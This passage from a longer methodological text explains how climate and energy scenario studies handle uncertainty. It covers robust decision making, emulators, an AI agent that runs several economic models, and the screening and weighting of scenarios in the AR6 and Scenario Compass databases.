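RDM needs no probabilities, but analysts still have to choose the range of each uncertain factor. In an invented example, a plan fails whenever gas costs more than $12. If the analysts sample prices evenly from $4 to $14, it fails in 20% of futures. If they sample from $4 to $20, it fails in 50%. The share of failures therefore means little by itself. The $12 threshold is more useful because it is the same in both samples.

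In *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025) used FTT:Power, a model that simulates how investors in 71 regions choose between power technologies. They varied policies as well as technical and economic factors, and published the ranges they used so that readers can see how much the results depend on them. They found much more uncertainty than most studies report. In the IEA's 2024 sensitivity analysis, by comparison, emissions in 2030 changed by only 1.6% in either direction.

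| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Solar power's learning rate | 11–28% per doubling |
| Onshore wind's learning rate | 6–19% per doubling |
| Time to build a solar plant | 0.5–3 years |
| Wait for a grid connection | 0–1 year |
| Growth rate of electricity demand | 20% above or below the projection |
| Fall in solar power's relative market value for each extra 1% of market share | 0.2–3.3% |

The last row measures *cannibalisation*. Solar panels in a region all produce during the same sunny hours, so adding more lowers the price each one earns. Globally, cannibalisation, construction times and grid connections accounted for most of the uncertainty and mattered more than regional price policies, including the US policy reversals.

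That ranking depends partly on the range set for each factor. Where a factor has a roughly proportional effect, doubling its range quadruples its contribution to the variance of the results. Burton and colleagues had little evidence on cannibalisation outside Europe and the United States, so they deliberately set a wide range, which was honest but also makes the factor look important. The grid range could have the opposite effect, because no future in the study has a wait of more than a year and the results don't cover longer queues.

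In India, packages that included rules to partly phase out fossil-fuelled power met their goals under a wider range of conditions than packages without them, although long construction times still hindered them. This finding depends less on the ranges, because every package was tested against the same futures, but it does depend on the model, which assumes that investors compare lifetime costs. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that investors in competitive markets look at expected profits, which probably makes renewables less attractive to them than they are in the model.

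### When every run shares the same structure

*Large Ensemble Exploration of Global Energy Transitions Under National Emissions Pledges* (Wessel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *parametric* uncertainty, about the numbers in a model, from *structural* uncertainty, about its equations. Wessel and colleagues ran the GCAM model 5,760 times, varying eleven factors. More runs of this kind reduce the risk of missing an important combination of numbers, but every run uses the same equations. If those equations omit something, such as a bank crisis that stops investment, all 5,760 runs omit it too.

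Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, also varied the model structure. They combined published versions of four components (society and the economy, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and climate damage) into 100 models. They calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each model, then tested every path in all 100 models, for a total of 10,000 combinations.

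The robust path, the one with the smallest worst-case regret, cuts net CO2 emissions to zero by 2050. About a fifth of the 100 paths reach net zero that early, and 30% take until after 2100. Peak warming on the robust path averages 2.2 °C, with a range of 1.8–2.6 °C across the models. Over all 10,000 combinations, it averages 2.6 °C and reaches as much as 5 °C. The path that maximises average welfare when every model gets equal weight reaches net zero nearly thirty years later than the robust path.

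Minimising regret favours fast cuts because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much (some 1,800 billion tonnes of CO2) causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regret is fifteen times as high. The worst cases come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, an effect economists still dispute. The minimax result therefore depends heavily on whether those models belong in the set.

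Rennels and colleagues answer that choosing the path with the smallest average regret also leads to zero emissions in 2050. But if regret is a difference in welfare and every model has equal weight, the policy with the smallest average regret is also the one with the highest average welfare. The two policies in the table above, for example, tie on both. Minimizing average regret and maximizing average welfare could give dates thirty years apart only if the team measured regret in a way that gives some models more weight, or if the 100 candidates included nothing close to the best average path. Some of the thirty-year gap may therefore have little to do with aversion to regret.

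Each of the 100 paths is also fixed in advance, whereas governments can change course when they learn how much damage warming does. Including such changes in the analysis would probably reduce the regret from both kinds of mistake. It would help less with emitting too much, because CO2 already in the air is hard to remove.

### Emulators

Computing time limits how many futures and structures a team can test. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ML-IAM v1.0*, cite a survey in which one GCAM run takes between half an hour and eight hours. At that speed, 5,760 runs would take between four months and five years if run one at a time. Burton and colleagues tested India's policies in thousands of futures using *emulators*, which are statistical models that learn to reproduce a slow model's results from a set of its runs.

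Shin and colleagues trained their emulator on scenarios that the IPCC had collected for its sixth assessment, covering 15 families of integrated assessment models. It takes 42 inputs, 37 of which describe the cost, efficiency and lifetime of power plants, and predicts energy from six sources and emissions of CO2, methane and nitrous oxide. A complete scenario takes 0.1 to 1 second, so 5,760 of them would take about 10 to 96 minutes. On scenarios held out of training, the three versions reached an R² of 0.971, 0.975 and 0.985, where 1 is a perfect match.

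The emulator lets users choose the model family, so they can easily check whether a policy fails in one family or in all of them. But it is based only on scenarios that modellers chose to run, and of the 3,131 in the database, 1,120 had complete enough data to use. The emulator also treats each region separately, without trade between regions.

It also takes the carbon price as an input, although in a least-cost run with an emissions limit the price is a result. Its response to a higher price therefore partly reflects what else was true of the published runs with high prices. Emulators trained on designed experiments avoid this problem. Shin and colleagues describe one, built on GCAM alone, that predicts 44 outputs from 12 systematically varied inputs. It is better suited to RDM, but it shares GCAM's structure.

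Tebaldi and Lamontagne note that scenario discovery wastes many runs on factors that turn out not to matter, and they propose also using an emulator to find the interesting regions first. The analyst can then run those futures in the full model. This check is worth doing anyway, because failures often lie at the edges of the factors' ranges, where the emulator has the fewest training examples.

### AI agents that run the models

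An AI agent, meaning a language model that can operate other software, can also reduce the work of connecting separate models. In *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models for rapid, multi-scenario analysis*, Golden, Indelicato and colleagues (2026) used one to analyse the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The agent wrote five scenarios, extracted input values from them, ran up to 16 models of oil, gas, shipping, fertiliser, water and the wider economy, and passed results from one to the next. The team repeated the analysis weekly for eight weeks. Analysts had to approve the work at three points, and every reported figure had to come from one of these models rather than from the language model.

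All 16 models ran for one scenario, but only five ran for each of the two most severe. The team called some of the agreement between models "mechanical". Four models gave the same 58.3% rise in the oil price because the agent had passed the figure from one to the others, so treating them as four independent estimates would lead to far too much confidence. The system reported disagreements between models, such as two shipping models' estimates of 31.2% and zero for the loss of fleet capacity.

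The researchers present as an insight that the largest oil-price rise, 60.5%, came in a long but contained closure, not in the most destructive scenario. But the same oil model gave a smaller rise for the destruction of major Gulf oil terminals (48.4%) than for a short, contained closure (54.8%). That is hard to believe, so a reviewer should check the inputs before accepting the finding. The rule against invented results does not cover errors in the inputs, because the language model extracts them from stories it wrote. Five scenarios are also far too few for scenario discovery. The system's main use for RDM would be to make it easier to test a policy in models with different structures.

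Modellers have not yet agreed on rules for such AI tools. A working group of the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) is drafting ethics guidelines and plans a survey of how members use AI, a database of examples and templates for good practice (IAMC, *Scientific Working Group (SWG) on Responsible AI for IAM Research (AI4IAM)*). Until the group publishes its guidelines, a reviewer can ask for the inputs that an AI system extracted, a record of which models ran in each scenario, and a comparison of the emulator with the original model in the futures where the policy failed.

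## Searching and screening a scenario database

Most people who need an answer from a long-run model cannot run one, so they search scenarios that other teams have published. Public databases make the search quick, but deciding which scenarios to keep is hard because many of them contain projections for 2025 that turned out to be wrong.

### Two public databases

One database holds the scenarios behind the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions, part of its sixth assessment (AR6). IIASA (2022), the Austrian research institute that hosts it, counts 3,131 scenarios from 188 modelling frameworks. Some cover the whole world and others a single country or sector. The IPCC's authors took submissions for 22 months and admitted only scenarios accepted for publication in a journal or an eligible report by 11 October 2021.

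Only 1,202 of the scenarios have a warming estimate, according to *Updated IPCC emissions scenarios no longer limit warming to 1.5°C* (Smith, Sanderson and Sandstad, 2025). To produce the estimates, analysts harmonised each scenario's emissions, filled in unreported gases from patterns in other scenarios, and ran the results through simple climate models.

The Scenario Compass succeeds that closed collection and accepts submissions at any time. The organisers publish a checked set of scenarios once a year. The database combines AR6 scenarios with newer ones, and the Bezos Earth Fund supports it (Scenario Compass Initiative's *About* page). It will also supply scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment. IAMC is seeking scenarios that run to at least 2040, and particularly encourages work on equity, overshoot and less conventional storylines (*Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass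 Initiative*). IPCC authors may flag a scenario as unfit for a particular purpose, but it stays in the database (Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7*).

The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Guided Exploration* calls the collection an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning it holds whatever scenarios modelling teams chose to submit. The share of scenarios with a given outcome is therefore not the probability of that outcome, though analysts can weight scenarios to correct for some of the imbalance.

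### What a record holds

Both databases use the table format that IIASA's *ece-docs* describes as the modelling community's standard. Each row gives a model, scenario, region, variable and unit, followed by a value for each year. For example, the Low Energy Demand scenario has the model name `MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM 1.0` and the scenario name `LowEnergyDemand_1.3_IPCC`. Its row for world coal use has the region `World`, the variable `Primary Energy|Coal` and the unit `EJ/yr`. A separate metadata table has one row per scenario, with its warming category and the results of any checks.

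A user needs both the model name and the scenario name to identify a scenario run, because several models often run a scenario of the same name. Variable names also differ between databases. Underground CO2 storage is `Carbon Capture|CCS` in the AR6 database and `Carbon Capture|Geological Storage` in the Scenario Compass, so someone who searches the AR6 database for the newer name could conclude that its scenarios store no CO2. Older projects sometimes report only total carbon capture, which includes CO2 that ends up in products.

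### Warming categories

The IPCC sorted its scenarios into eight categories:

- C1 limits warming to 1.5 °C in 2100, with at most about 0.1 °C of overshoot on the way.
- C2 returns to 1.5 °C after a larger overshoot.
- C3 keeps warming below 2 °C with a probability above 67%, and C4 with a probability above 50%.
- C5, C6 and C7 stay below 2.5 °C, 3 °C and 4 °C, and C8 exceeds 4 °C.

In *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, Riahi, Clarke and colleagues introduced new categories for the Scenario Compass, GW0 to GW8, based mainly on peak warming. They also separated scenarios where warming is falling at the end of the century from those where it is still rising, because the latter could move into a higher category after 2100.

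The category numbers in the two systems do not always match. For example, a scenario that reaches 3.7 °C belongs to C7 in the old system and GW8 in the new one.

### A query, step by step

Suppose a ministry wants to know how far world greenhouse gas emissions must fall by 2035 for warming to be likely to stay below 2 °C.

1. *State the question.* "Likely" here means a probability of at least 67%.
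2. *Pick the variable and year.* The variable is total greenhouse gas emissions for the world in 2035, as a percentage change from 2019.
3. *Filter by warming category.* The match is C3 in the old system and GW3b in the new one.
4. *Apply vetting*, which removes scenarios that do not fit historical data. In the 2025 edition of the Scenario Compass, 81 C3 scenarios remain, with a median cut of 36% and a 5–95% range of 23–56%.
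5. *Decide on feasibility and sustainability flags.* Without the flagged scenarios, 37 remain in GW3b, with a median cut of 47% and a range of 30–55%.
6. *Count what is left.* Thirty-seven is enough for a range, but two or three would not be.
7. *Report the range, the number of scenarios and the filters.*

The ministry's answer is therefore "47% below 2019, with a range of 30–55% across 37 vetted and unflagged scenarios". Before the fifth step, it would have been 36%, close to the 35% that UNEP gives for a 2 °C pathway. Part of the difference may come from the switch between category systems, but most of it probably comes from the flags. The median cut for 2030 is 21% in both sets, so the choice of filter barely matters for a ministry that needs only a 2030 figure.

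### Vetting on coal use

The 2025 edition checks each scenario's CO2 emissions, final energy, coal, gas, oil and nuclear power in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025. A scenario fails if any value differs from the historical one by more than the tolerance, which is 25% for most values and 40% for energy use in 2020 because of the pandemic. For coal in 2025, the reference value is 200.4 exajoules (EJ), so a scenario's coal use must be between 150.3 and 250.5 EJ to pass.

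| Year | Reference coal use (EJ) | Passed | Failed | Did not report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 153.5 | 1,482 | 0 | 113 |
| 2015 | 162.0 | 1,535 | 0 | 60 |
| 2020 | 160.0 | 1,582 | 1 | 12 |
| 2025 | 200.4 | 572 | 966 | 57 |

Almost every scenario matches the past up to 2020, but three in five fail the check for 2025. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the rapid emission cuts that most of the IPCC's mitigation scenarios assumed after 2020, which did not happen. A scenario that starts from 160 EJ of coal use in 2020 falls below the accepted range if coal use drops by more than 6% by 2025, but would have to increase it by 57% to exceed the range. The scenarios that failed therefore almost certainly had coal use that was too low.

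The 2025 reference value for coal looks too high. According to IAMC's *Descriptions*, it is extrapolated from data for 2022 and 2023. Burning coal emits about 95 kg of CO2 per gigajoule, so the 38 EJ rise in the coal reference since 2015 would add about 3.7 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO2 a year. But the reference for all CO2 from energy and industry rises by only 3.8 Gt over the same period, which leaves almost nothing for the 43 EJ combined rise in the oil and gas references. At least one of these values must be wrong, most likely the one for coal. If coal use in 2025 were 180 EJ, for example, the lower limit would be 135 EJ and some of the 966 scenarios would have passed.

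Nuclear power caused the next-largest number of failures, with 698 scenarios outside the range for 2025.

The 57 scenarios that did not report coal use also drop out of the benchmarks, even if their coal figures would have been acceptable. The website hides failed scenarios by default but lets users show them, according to the Scenario Compass Initiative's *Methodology*.

### Feasibility flags: solar capacity in 2030

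Feasibility criteria test whether a scenario's near future is plausible, whereas vetting concerns the past. For technologies that take years to build, the limits are based on lists of projects. A scenario raises a major concern if it captures more than 458 million tonnes of CO2 in 2030, which is 10% more than all plants operating, under construction or announced in 2024 would capture together. Of the 1,550 scenarios that could be assessed, 489 exceed this limit.

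Companies can build solar farms much faster, so the limits for solar come from a market outlook. Each limit has the form:

Limit = margin × (existing capacity + share × expected additions)

Working backwards from the published limits, existing capacity in 2023 was about 1,383 GW, and the outlook expected about 4,261 GW more by 2030.

| Limit for 2030 | Calculation | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Too low, major concern | 0.90 × (1,383 + 37.5% of 4,261) | 2,683 GW |
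| Too low, medium concern | 0.95 × (1,383 + 75% of 4,261) | 4,350 GW |
| Too high, medium concern | 1.05 × (1,383 + 150% of 4,261) | 8,164 GW |
| Too high, major concern | 1.10 × (1,383 + 200% of 4,261) | 10,896 GW |

The outlook implies about 5,640 GW. A scenario with 2,000 GW in 2030 raises a major concern because the industry would have to shrink abruptly to build so little. It probably also overstates the need for nuclear power or carbon capture, since other sources would have to supply the missing electricity.

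Of the 1,273 scenarios that report solar capacity, 367 raise a major concern and 1,021 raise at least a medium one. These counts include scenarios with too much solar capacity as well as too little. The criterion for total wind capacity has only lower limits, and 654 of the 1,326 scenarios that report wind capacity are below the medium-concern limit of 1,719 GW. Underestimating renewables is therefore common in the database.

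Some modellers had also reported solar capacities far too small to produce the electricity in their own scenarios. IAMC's *Summary* describes an exception for these cases, which reduces a major concern to a medium one if solar panels generate more than 10.5 EJ in 2030. The exception is reasonable because 10.5 EJ is about 2,900 TWh, roughly what 2,683 GW of panels would produce at an average of 12% of capacity.

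Sustainability criteria concern whether a future would be desirable apart from its effect on the climate. They flag scenarios that use a lot of bioenergy, store too much CO2 underground or leave people with too little food.

Analysts also need to decide how to treat missing data when screening. The 322 scenarios that do not report solar capacity are labelled "not assigned" for it, as are the 1,019 that do not report data for food. An analyst who treats "not assigned" as a pass may keep scenarios that would have failed.

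### From 1,595 scenarios to 162

Modellers had submitted 1,595 scenarios to the Scenario Compass by the 2025 edition, of which 347 passed the vetting. Removing those that raised feasibility or sustainability concerns left 162. The organisers almost certainly removed only scenarios with major concerns, because just 184 of the 1,595 submitted scenarios raise no medium or major concern about CO2 storage in 2030.

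The abstract of the benchmarks paper describes the scenarios as developed since AR6, but the counts by project show that 293 of the 347 vetted scenarios come from the AR6 database. The newer scenarios passed vetting less often (54 of 339) than those from AR6 (293 of 1,256), so a recently published scenario does not necessarily use recent data. None of the 122 scenarios from ENGAGE, a large European research project, passed, while all 21 passed in the latest set from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks.

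The effect also differs by model. Of TIAM-ECN's 47 scenarios, 45 passed, while none of COFFEE's 100 did. COFFEE also produced one of the new marker scenarios for climate modellers, so this result reflects the age of the submitted runs more than the model itself. But five model families now supply 303 of the 347 vetted scenarios, and the ranges partly reflect how those five work.

### The 2025 benchmarks

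The table shows medians for the 162 scenarios. Emissions changes cover all greenhouse gases and are relative to 2019.

| Category | Warming | Nearest AR6 category | Scenarios | Change by 2035 | Change by 2050 | Net-zero CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GW0, GW1 | Peak below 1.6 °C, 1.5 °C or less in 2100 | C1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| GW2a | Peak below 1.7 °C, back to 1.5 °C by 2100 | Most of C2 | 3 | −60% | −89% | 2050 |
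| GW2b | Peak below 1.7 °C, not back to 1.5 °C by 2100 | None | 2 | −58% | −85% | 2066 |
| GW3a | Likely below 2 °C, back to 1.5 °C by 2100 | Upper part of C2 | 5 | −45% | −68% | 2062 |
| GW3b | Likely below 2 °C | C3 | 37 | −47% | −73% | 2070 |
| GW4 | Below 2 °C | C4 | 28 | −39% | −65% | 2080 |
| GW5 | Below 2.5 °C | C5 | 38 | −23% | −45% | 2098 |
| GW6 | Below 3 °C | C6 | 19 | −16% | −25% | – |
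| GW7 | Below 3.5 °C | Lower part of C7 | 13 | 0% | +2% | – |
| GW8 | Above 3.5 °C | Rest of C7, and C8 | 17 | +23% | +40% | – |

*Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways* reports that the lowest peak warming the recent literature supports is around 1.7 °C. Staying within that peak requires emissions cuts of around 60% by 2035 and 90% by 2050, with net-zero CO2 around 2050. The net-zero date comes from the three scenarios in GW2a, which reach net zero between 2047 and 2060. With so few scenarios, a report should list each one instead of quoting a median.

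A single benchmark, such as emissions cuts by 2050, can make a more ambitious goal look easier. GW3a scenarios return to 1.5 °C by 2100, but they cut emissions less by 2050 than GW3b scenarios, which do not return to 1.5 °C. The GW3a scenarios make up for it by removing a median of 22 Gt of CO2 a year at the end of the century.

The net-zero dates are calculated only from scenarios that reach net zero by 2100. In the vetted set, only 12 of the 64 C5 scenarios do, so the median date for C5 does not describe the other 52.

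Riahi and colleagues also warn against combining the extremes of several benchmarks into one ideal scenario. Within a warming category, scenarios that burn more oil and gas also capture more CO2, so a user cannot pair the highest oil use from one scenario with the lowest carbon capture from another.

The paper's supplement gives the same cumulative CO2 totals, row by row, for the vetted set and the final 162 scenarios, although the corresponding rows cover different scenarios. This is probably a copying error, so it is safer to calculate a carbon budget from the database.

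### The 2026 criteria

All these figures use the 2025 edition's tolerance of 25%. *Edition 2026-06-01* (2026) kept that tolerance for world energy and emissions. The site that now publishes the criteria uses a tolerance of 20%. Verpoort, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) list its version as 2026.08.03 in *Scenario Evaluation Criteria*. With a 20% tolerance and the same reference value, the lower limit for coal would rise to 160.3 EJ, and a scenario that held coal use at its 2020 level of 160.0 EJ would narrowly fail. The reference values have also changed, because the current edition extrapolates energy use from growth between 2021 and 2023.

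An updated edition of IAMC's *Descriptions* also vets land use, farm emissions, and solar and wind capacity in 2025, so a scenario with too little solar could fail outright instead of being flagged. It bases the solar limits for 2030 on capacity in 2024, and it narrows the acceptable range for food from 2,100–5,000 kilocalories per person per day to 2,520–3,750.

"Vetted" therefore means something different in each edition. An analyst should cite the database release and the version of the criteria, because others need both to repeat the search.

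### Whose thresholds?

The choice of limit for bioenergy strongly affects screening results. In the 2025 edition, bioenergy use above 100 EJ a year is a medium concern and use above 245 EJ is a major one. Of the 1,578 scenarios that report bioenergy, 1,278 exceed the lower limit and 256 exceed the higher one. The studies behind the limits disagree widely. One puts the sustainable maximum between 100 and 300 EJ, while another finds high risks above 120 EJ. Screening out scenarios above 120 EJ would remove most of the database.

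The Scenario Compass Initiative describes its thresholds as expert judgements. A panel reviews them every year after public consultation, and users of the website can set their own. This option is useful to researchers with time to experiment, but most readers will see only the published benchmarks, which use the default thresholds.

The initiative also reports that, once the flagged scenarios are removed, those limiting warming to 1.5 °C cut emissions faster in the next 25 years and rely less on speculative carbon removal. This partly follows from the filter, because scenarios that store less CO2 have to cut emissions earlier to reach the same temperature. The finding is still useful to a government that shares the panel's doubts about storage, but it is not independent evidence that early cuts are better.

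Fixed limits have an advantage over the common practice of dropping statistical outliers. An outlier test removes whatever is unusual, including a good idea that only one team has tried. If a scenario is excluded because it exceeds a limit on coal or bioenergy, critics can dispute that reason. Scheifinger and colleagues stress that the Scenario Compass does not remove scenarios for being statistical outliers.

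### Tying the set to recent trends

Critics can object that vetting favours futures that resemble the recent past. It rejects a scenario in which governments began closing coal plants in 2020 but accepts one in which they waited until 2030. Only 5 of the 347 vetted scenarios fall in C1, compared with 97 of the 1,202 that the IPCC assessed. The rejected scenarios may contain the most detailed work on rapid change, such as how quickly a grid could absorb wind power.

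The defence is strong when the question is about timing. A scenario with too little coal in 2025 leaves out emissions that have already happened and plants that companies have already built, so its net-zero date can no longer be met. An outdated start matters much less for a question about how a low-carbon system would work in 2060, and an analyst could reasonably keep scenarios that failed the screening and say so.

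Vetting is also looser than its failure rate suggests. The allowed range for coal spans 100 EJ, equivalent to about 9.5 Gt of CO2 a year. A scenario can pass with 30 Gt of CO2 from energy and industry in 2025, although the reference value is 39.4 Gt. Researchers may therefore still need to adjust a vetted scenario's starting emissions before estimating the warming it would cause.

### When old scenarios change category

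Updating a scenario's starting point to match actual emissions can move it into another warming category, even if its policies are unchanged. Suppose a scenario's emissions are 40 Gt of CO2 in 2020 and fall in a straight line to zero in 2040, reaching 30 Gt in 2025. If actual emissions stay at 40 Gt through 2025, the missed cuts add 25 Gt by then. If the analyst closes the 10 Gt gap steadily by 2040, that adds another 75 Gt. At roughly 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt, the extra 100 Gt causes about 0.05 °C of warming. A scenario that peaked at 1.57 °C would now peak at about 1.62 °C and move from C1 to C2.

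In *Updated IPCC-assessed emissions scenarios cannot limit warming to 1.5°C*, Gohar, Mathison and colleagues repeated this kind of update on the IPCC's scenarios with starting years from 2014 to 2023. They also reset human-caused warming to date, which averaged 0.97 °C over the ten years to 2014 and 1.19 °C over the ten years to 2023. The IPCC had placed 97 scenarios in C1, about ten of which never passed 1.5 °C. After the update, none stays below 1.5 °C, and Smith and colleagues found that only a handful still have a low overshoot.

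The IPCC's categories were conditional on emission cuts that did not happen, so the IPCC had not miscalculated. A company or government that set a target from a C1 scenario in 2022 should check which category that scenario now belongs to. Its own emissions path may be unchanged while the world's chance of staying below 1.5 °C has gone.

Harmonising corrects the emissions but not the underlying model run, which still has too little coal and perhaps too much nuclear power. Correcting those energy figures requires a new run.

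Updating old scenarios and filtering them lead to similar conclusions. *Updated scenarios show 1.5°C overshoot is unavoidable but limitable* finds that immediate, deep cuts could still limit peak warming to around 1.7 °C and bring it back below 1.5 °C before 2100. A scenario from Climate Analytics (2025) and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research also peaks at around 1.7 °C. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups share researchers and models. The Scenario Compass's vetted set also includes a scenario from the same project as the Climate Analytics report, *Rescuing 1.5°C*.

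## Comparing sets of scenarios

Vetting removes scenarios that no longer fit the recent past, but the remaining set is still an ensemble of opportunity, meaning a collection of whatever scenarios were available, so its median does not show how likely an outcome is.

Suppose five scenarios reach net-zero emissions in 2050, 2050, 2050, 2060 and 2070, so the median is 2050. The first three are near-copies, because one team ran the same scenario with three slightly different battery costs. If these three together get the weight of one scenario, each date counts equally and the median moves to 2060, even though the analyst has no new information about energy or climate.

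Near-copies also distort published comparisons. In its 2026 report, the IEF counted 14 scenarios in which oil demand grows to 2050, 14 in which it falls and one in which it stays flat, and saw this as a sign of a "fundamental division within the scenario modelling community". But seven of the 14 growing scenarios are cases from a single EIA outlook, which differ in economic growth, oil prices or technology costs. Counting that outlook once would leave eight scenarios in which demand grows and 14 in which it falls. The IEF also draws a median path for total energy demand through 34 published scenarios and calls it robust. Six of the seven highest scenarios in 2050 are EIA cases, so counting the EIA once would lower this median too.

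Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues (2022), in *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights*, point out that using the raw distribution of scenarios in a set implicitly treats them all as equally probable. Even a deliberately sampled ensemble, like those in the robustness tests described earlier, is not a perfect statistical sample. There is no true distribution of futures to compare a set with, so they call a set biased if it contains too many or too few of some models or assumptions for the question at hand.

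Missing scenarios can also cause bias, because often only the most optimistic models find a way to meet the strictest targets. In a hypothetical case, three models estimate that limiting warming to 2 °C would cost 1%, 2% and 3% of GDP, an average of 2%. For 1.5 °C, the first two models estimate 2% and 4%, and the third finds no way to meet the target. The average is now 3%, so the stricter target seems to cost 50% more. But in the two models that met both targets, the average cost doubles from 1.5% to 3%.

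### Weighting the scenarios

Dropping a scenario gives it a weight of 0, and keeping it gives it a weight of 1. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C dropped 13 scenarios by one modelling group from its emissions statistics because their emissions were almost identical, but kept them for other questions. Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, turned such decisions into a formula that also allows weights between 0 and 1:

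Weight = relevance × quality / similarity

A scenario's weight is its relevance to the question times its quality, divided by its similarity to other scenarios. Relevance and quality both run from 0 to 1. Similarity is 1 for a scenario unlike any other and rises with every near-copy. A fully relevant scenario with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 2 has a weight of 0.4. A quality score that falls gradually as a scenario departs from historical data can replace pass-or-fail vetting.

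For a single variable, such as CO2 emissions, the calculation is:

Similarity = 1 + the sum, over all other scenarios, of exp(−(d / σ)²)

Here *d* is the typical distance between the two scenarios' paths, and σ is the distance at which the analyst stops considering two scenarios very similar. An exact copy adds 1 to the sum, a scenario at distance σ adds 0.37, and one at 2σ adds 0.02. With several variables, the analyst averages these terms, giving more weight to the variables that matter most.

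The choice of σ can decide the result. In the example of five net-zero dates, with the date as the only variable, a σ of 5 years gives the three copies a weight of about a third each, and the median is 2060. With a σ of 20 years, the formula treats 2050 and 2060 as nearly the same, so the 2060 scenario loses as much weight as the copies do, and the median is 2050 again.

Beath and colleagues applied the formula to the IPCC's 2022 database. They compared scenarios on eight variables, including CO2 emissions, GDP, the carbon price and carbon capture, and based σ on how far models diverge when they run the same scenario. In C1, the strictest 1.5 °C category, weighting by similarity alone moved the median year of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088. The median year of net-zero CO2 moved by less than a year, and median carbon capture and storage in 2070 rose by 13%.

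The ten-year shift in the median makes the change look larger than it is. Only 50 of the 97 scenarios in C1 reach net-zero greenhouse gases this century, so the median is the 49th date, the second-latest of the 50. Dates are sparse at the end of a distribution, so a small change in weights can move the median a long way. Among the 50 scenarios that reach net zero, the median moved only from 2071 to 2068.

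Beath and colleagues conclude that the IPCC's benchmarks were somewhat conservative. The direction of the shift is well supported, since the supplement to *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* reports an earlier date for every combination of variables and σ the team tried. The size is much less certain, and this evidence does not justify treating 2088 as a better target date for a government than 2098.

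The weights also made the set only slightly more balanced. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each contributor's share, fell by 11% for projects in C1. Changing the shares of three projects from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30% would lower the index by about as much. The mix of policy assumptions, however, became less balanced in almost every version.

The choice of variables can also hide what makes a scenario unusual. The Low Energy Demand scenario has one of the ten lowest weights in C1, although Beath and colleagues expect unconventional scenarios, including those with low energy demand, to receive more weight. This is probably because the eight variables exclude final energy use, the scenario's most distinctive feature. The team left it out because it tends to move with CO2 emissions.

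A deeper problem is that the formula reduces the weights of similar results equally, whether they are copies or independent confirmation. If one team submits the same run three times, the extra two add no evidence, but agreement among three teams using different models is evidence. Beath and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that people could choose weights to suit a preferred story, so a report that uses weights should publish them alongside the unweighted result.

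### Leaving out one model or project

A simpler check, the *jack-knife* test, is to remove one contributor at a time and recalculate. Suppose the three near-copies in the net-zero example come from one project. Removing that project moves the median from 2050 to 2065, while removing either of the other two scenarios leaves it at 2050. The median therefore depends on a single project, and readers should know this whether or not the analyst uses weights.

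Beath and colleagues did this for 10 model families and 25 projects in the IPCC's database. After weighting, the early end of the range of net-zero dates in C1 depended less on any one contributor, but the median net-zero date for greenhouse gases depended more on individual contributors. That median was earliest when ENGAGE, the project with the most C1 scenarios, was left out. This is another reason not to rely on the exact year 2088.

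### Splitting a difference into its causes

Once an analyst has a fair set of scenarios, the next task is to find out why they differ. One way is to split the emissions gap between two scenarios among the four factors that multiply to give emissions: population, GDP per person, energy use per unit of GDP, and CO2 per unit of energy. The figures here are invented and describe the world in 2050.

| Factor | Scenario A | Scenario B | Contribution to the gap |
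|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 9 billion | 10 billion | +3.1 Gt |
| Income per person | $30,000 | $24,000 | −6.6 Gt |
| Energy per dollar | 2.0 MJ | 2.5 MJ | +6.6 Gt |
| CO2 per unit of energy | 40 g per MJ | 65 g per MJ | +14.3 Gt |
| CO2 emissions | 21.6 Gt | 39.0 Gt | +17.4 Gt |

Each contribution is:

Gap × ln(B's factor / A's factor) / ln(B's emissions / A's emissions)

For population, this is 17.4 × ln(10/9) / ln(39/21.6) = 3.1 Gt. Logarithms are useful because the factors multiply. Switching the factors one at a time from A's values to B's gives population 2.4 Gt if it changes first and 3.9 Gt if it changes last. The logarithmic result does not depend on the order, but the method fails when emissions are zero or negative. Analysts can then apply it to emissions before subtracting CO2 removal, and report removal separately.

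Most of the gap in the table comes from higher CO2 emissions per unit of energy. The effects of lower income and less efficient energy use cancel out, perhaps because poorer economies keep old equipment for longer. The split shows which factors differ between scenarios but not why, since a carbon price, for example, can reduce both energy use and CO2 per unit of energy.

*Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (Zhang, 2026) ranks 126 scenarios from six integrated assessment models by the last factor alone, CO2 per unit of primary energy. It reduces each scenario's path to a single speed, expressed as the number of years needed to halve the 2010 level. In 31 scenarios this takes 10 to 20 years, and in 13 it takes more than 90. The ranking closely follows each scenario's climate target. All five standard storylines appear in every speed group except the slowest, so the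 target matters more to this factor than the storyline does. A single speed cannot show a sudden change, such as one caused by a policy that starts late.

Zhang notes that about 70% of the scenarios halve this figure in less than the nearly 60 years the European Union took, and suggests the set may be optimistic. But most of these scenarios are target-driven, so their speed reflects the targets more than optimism.

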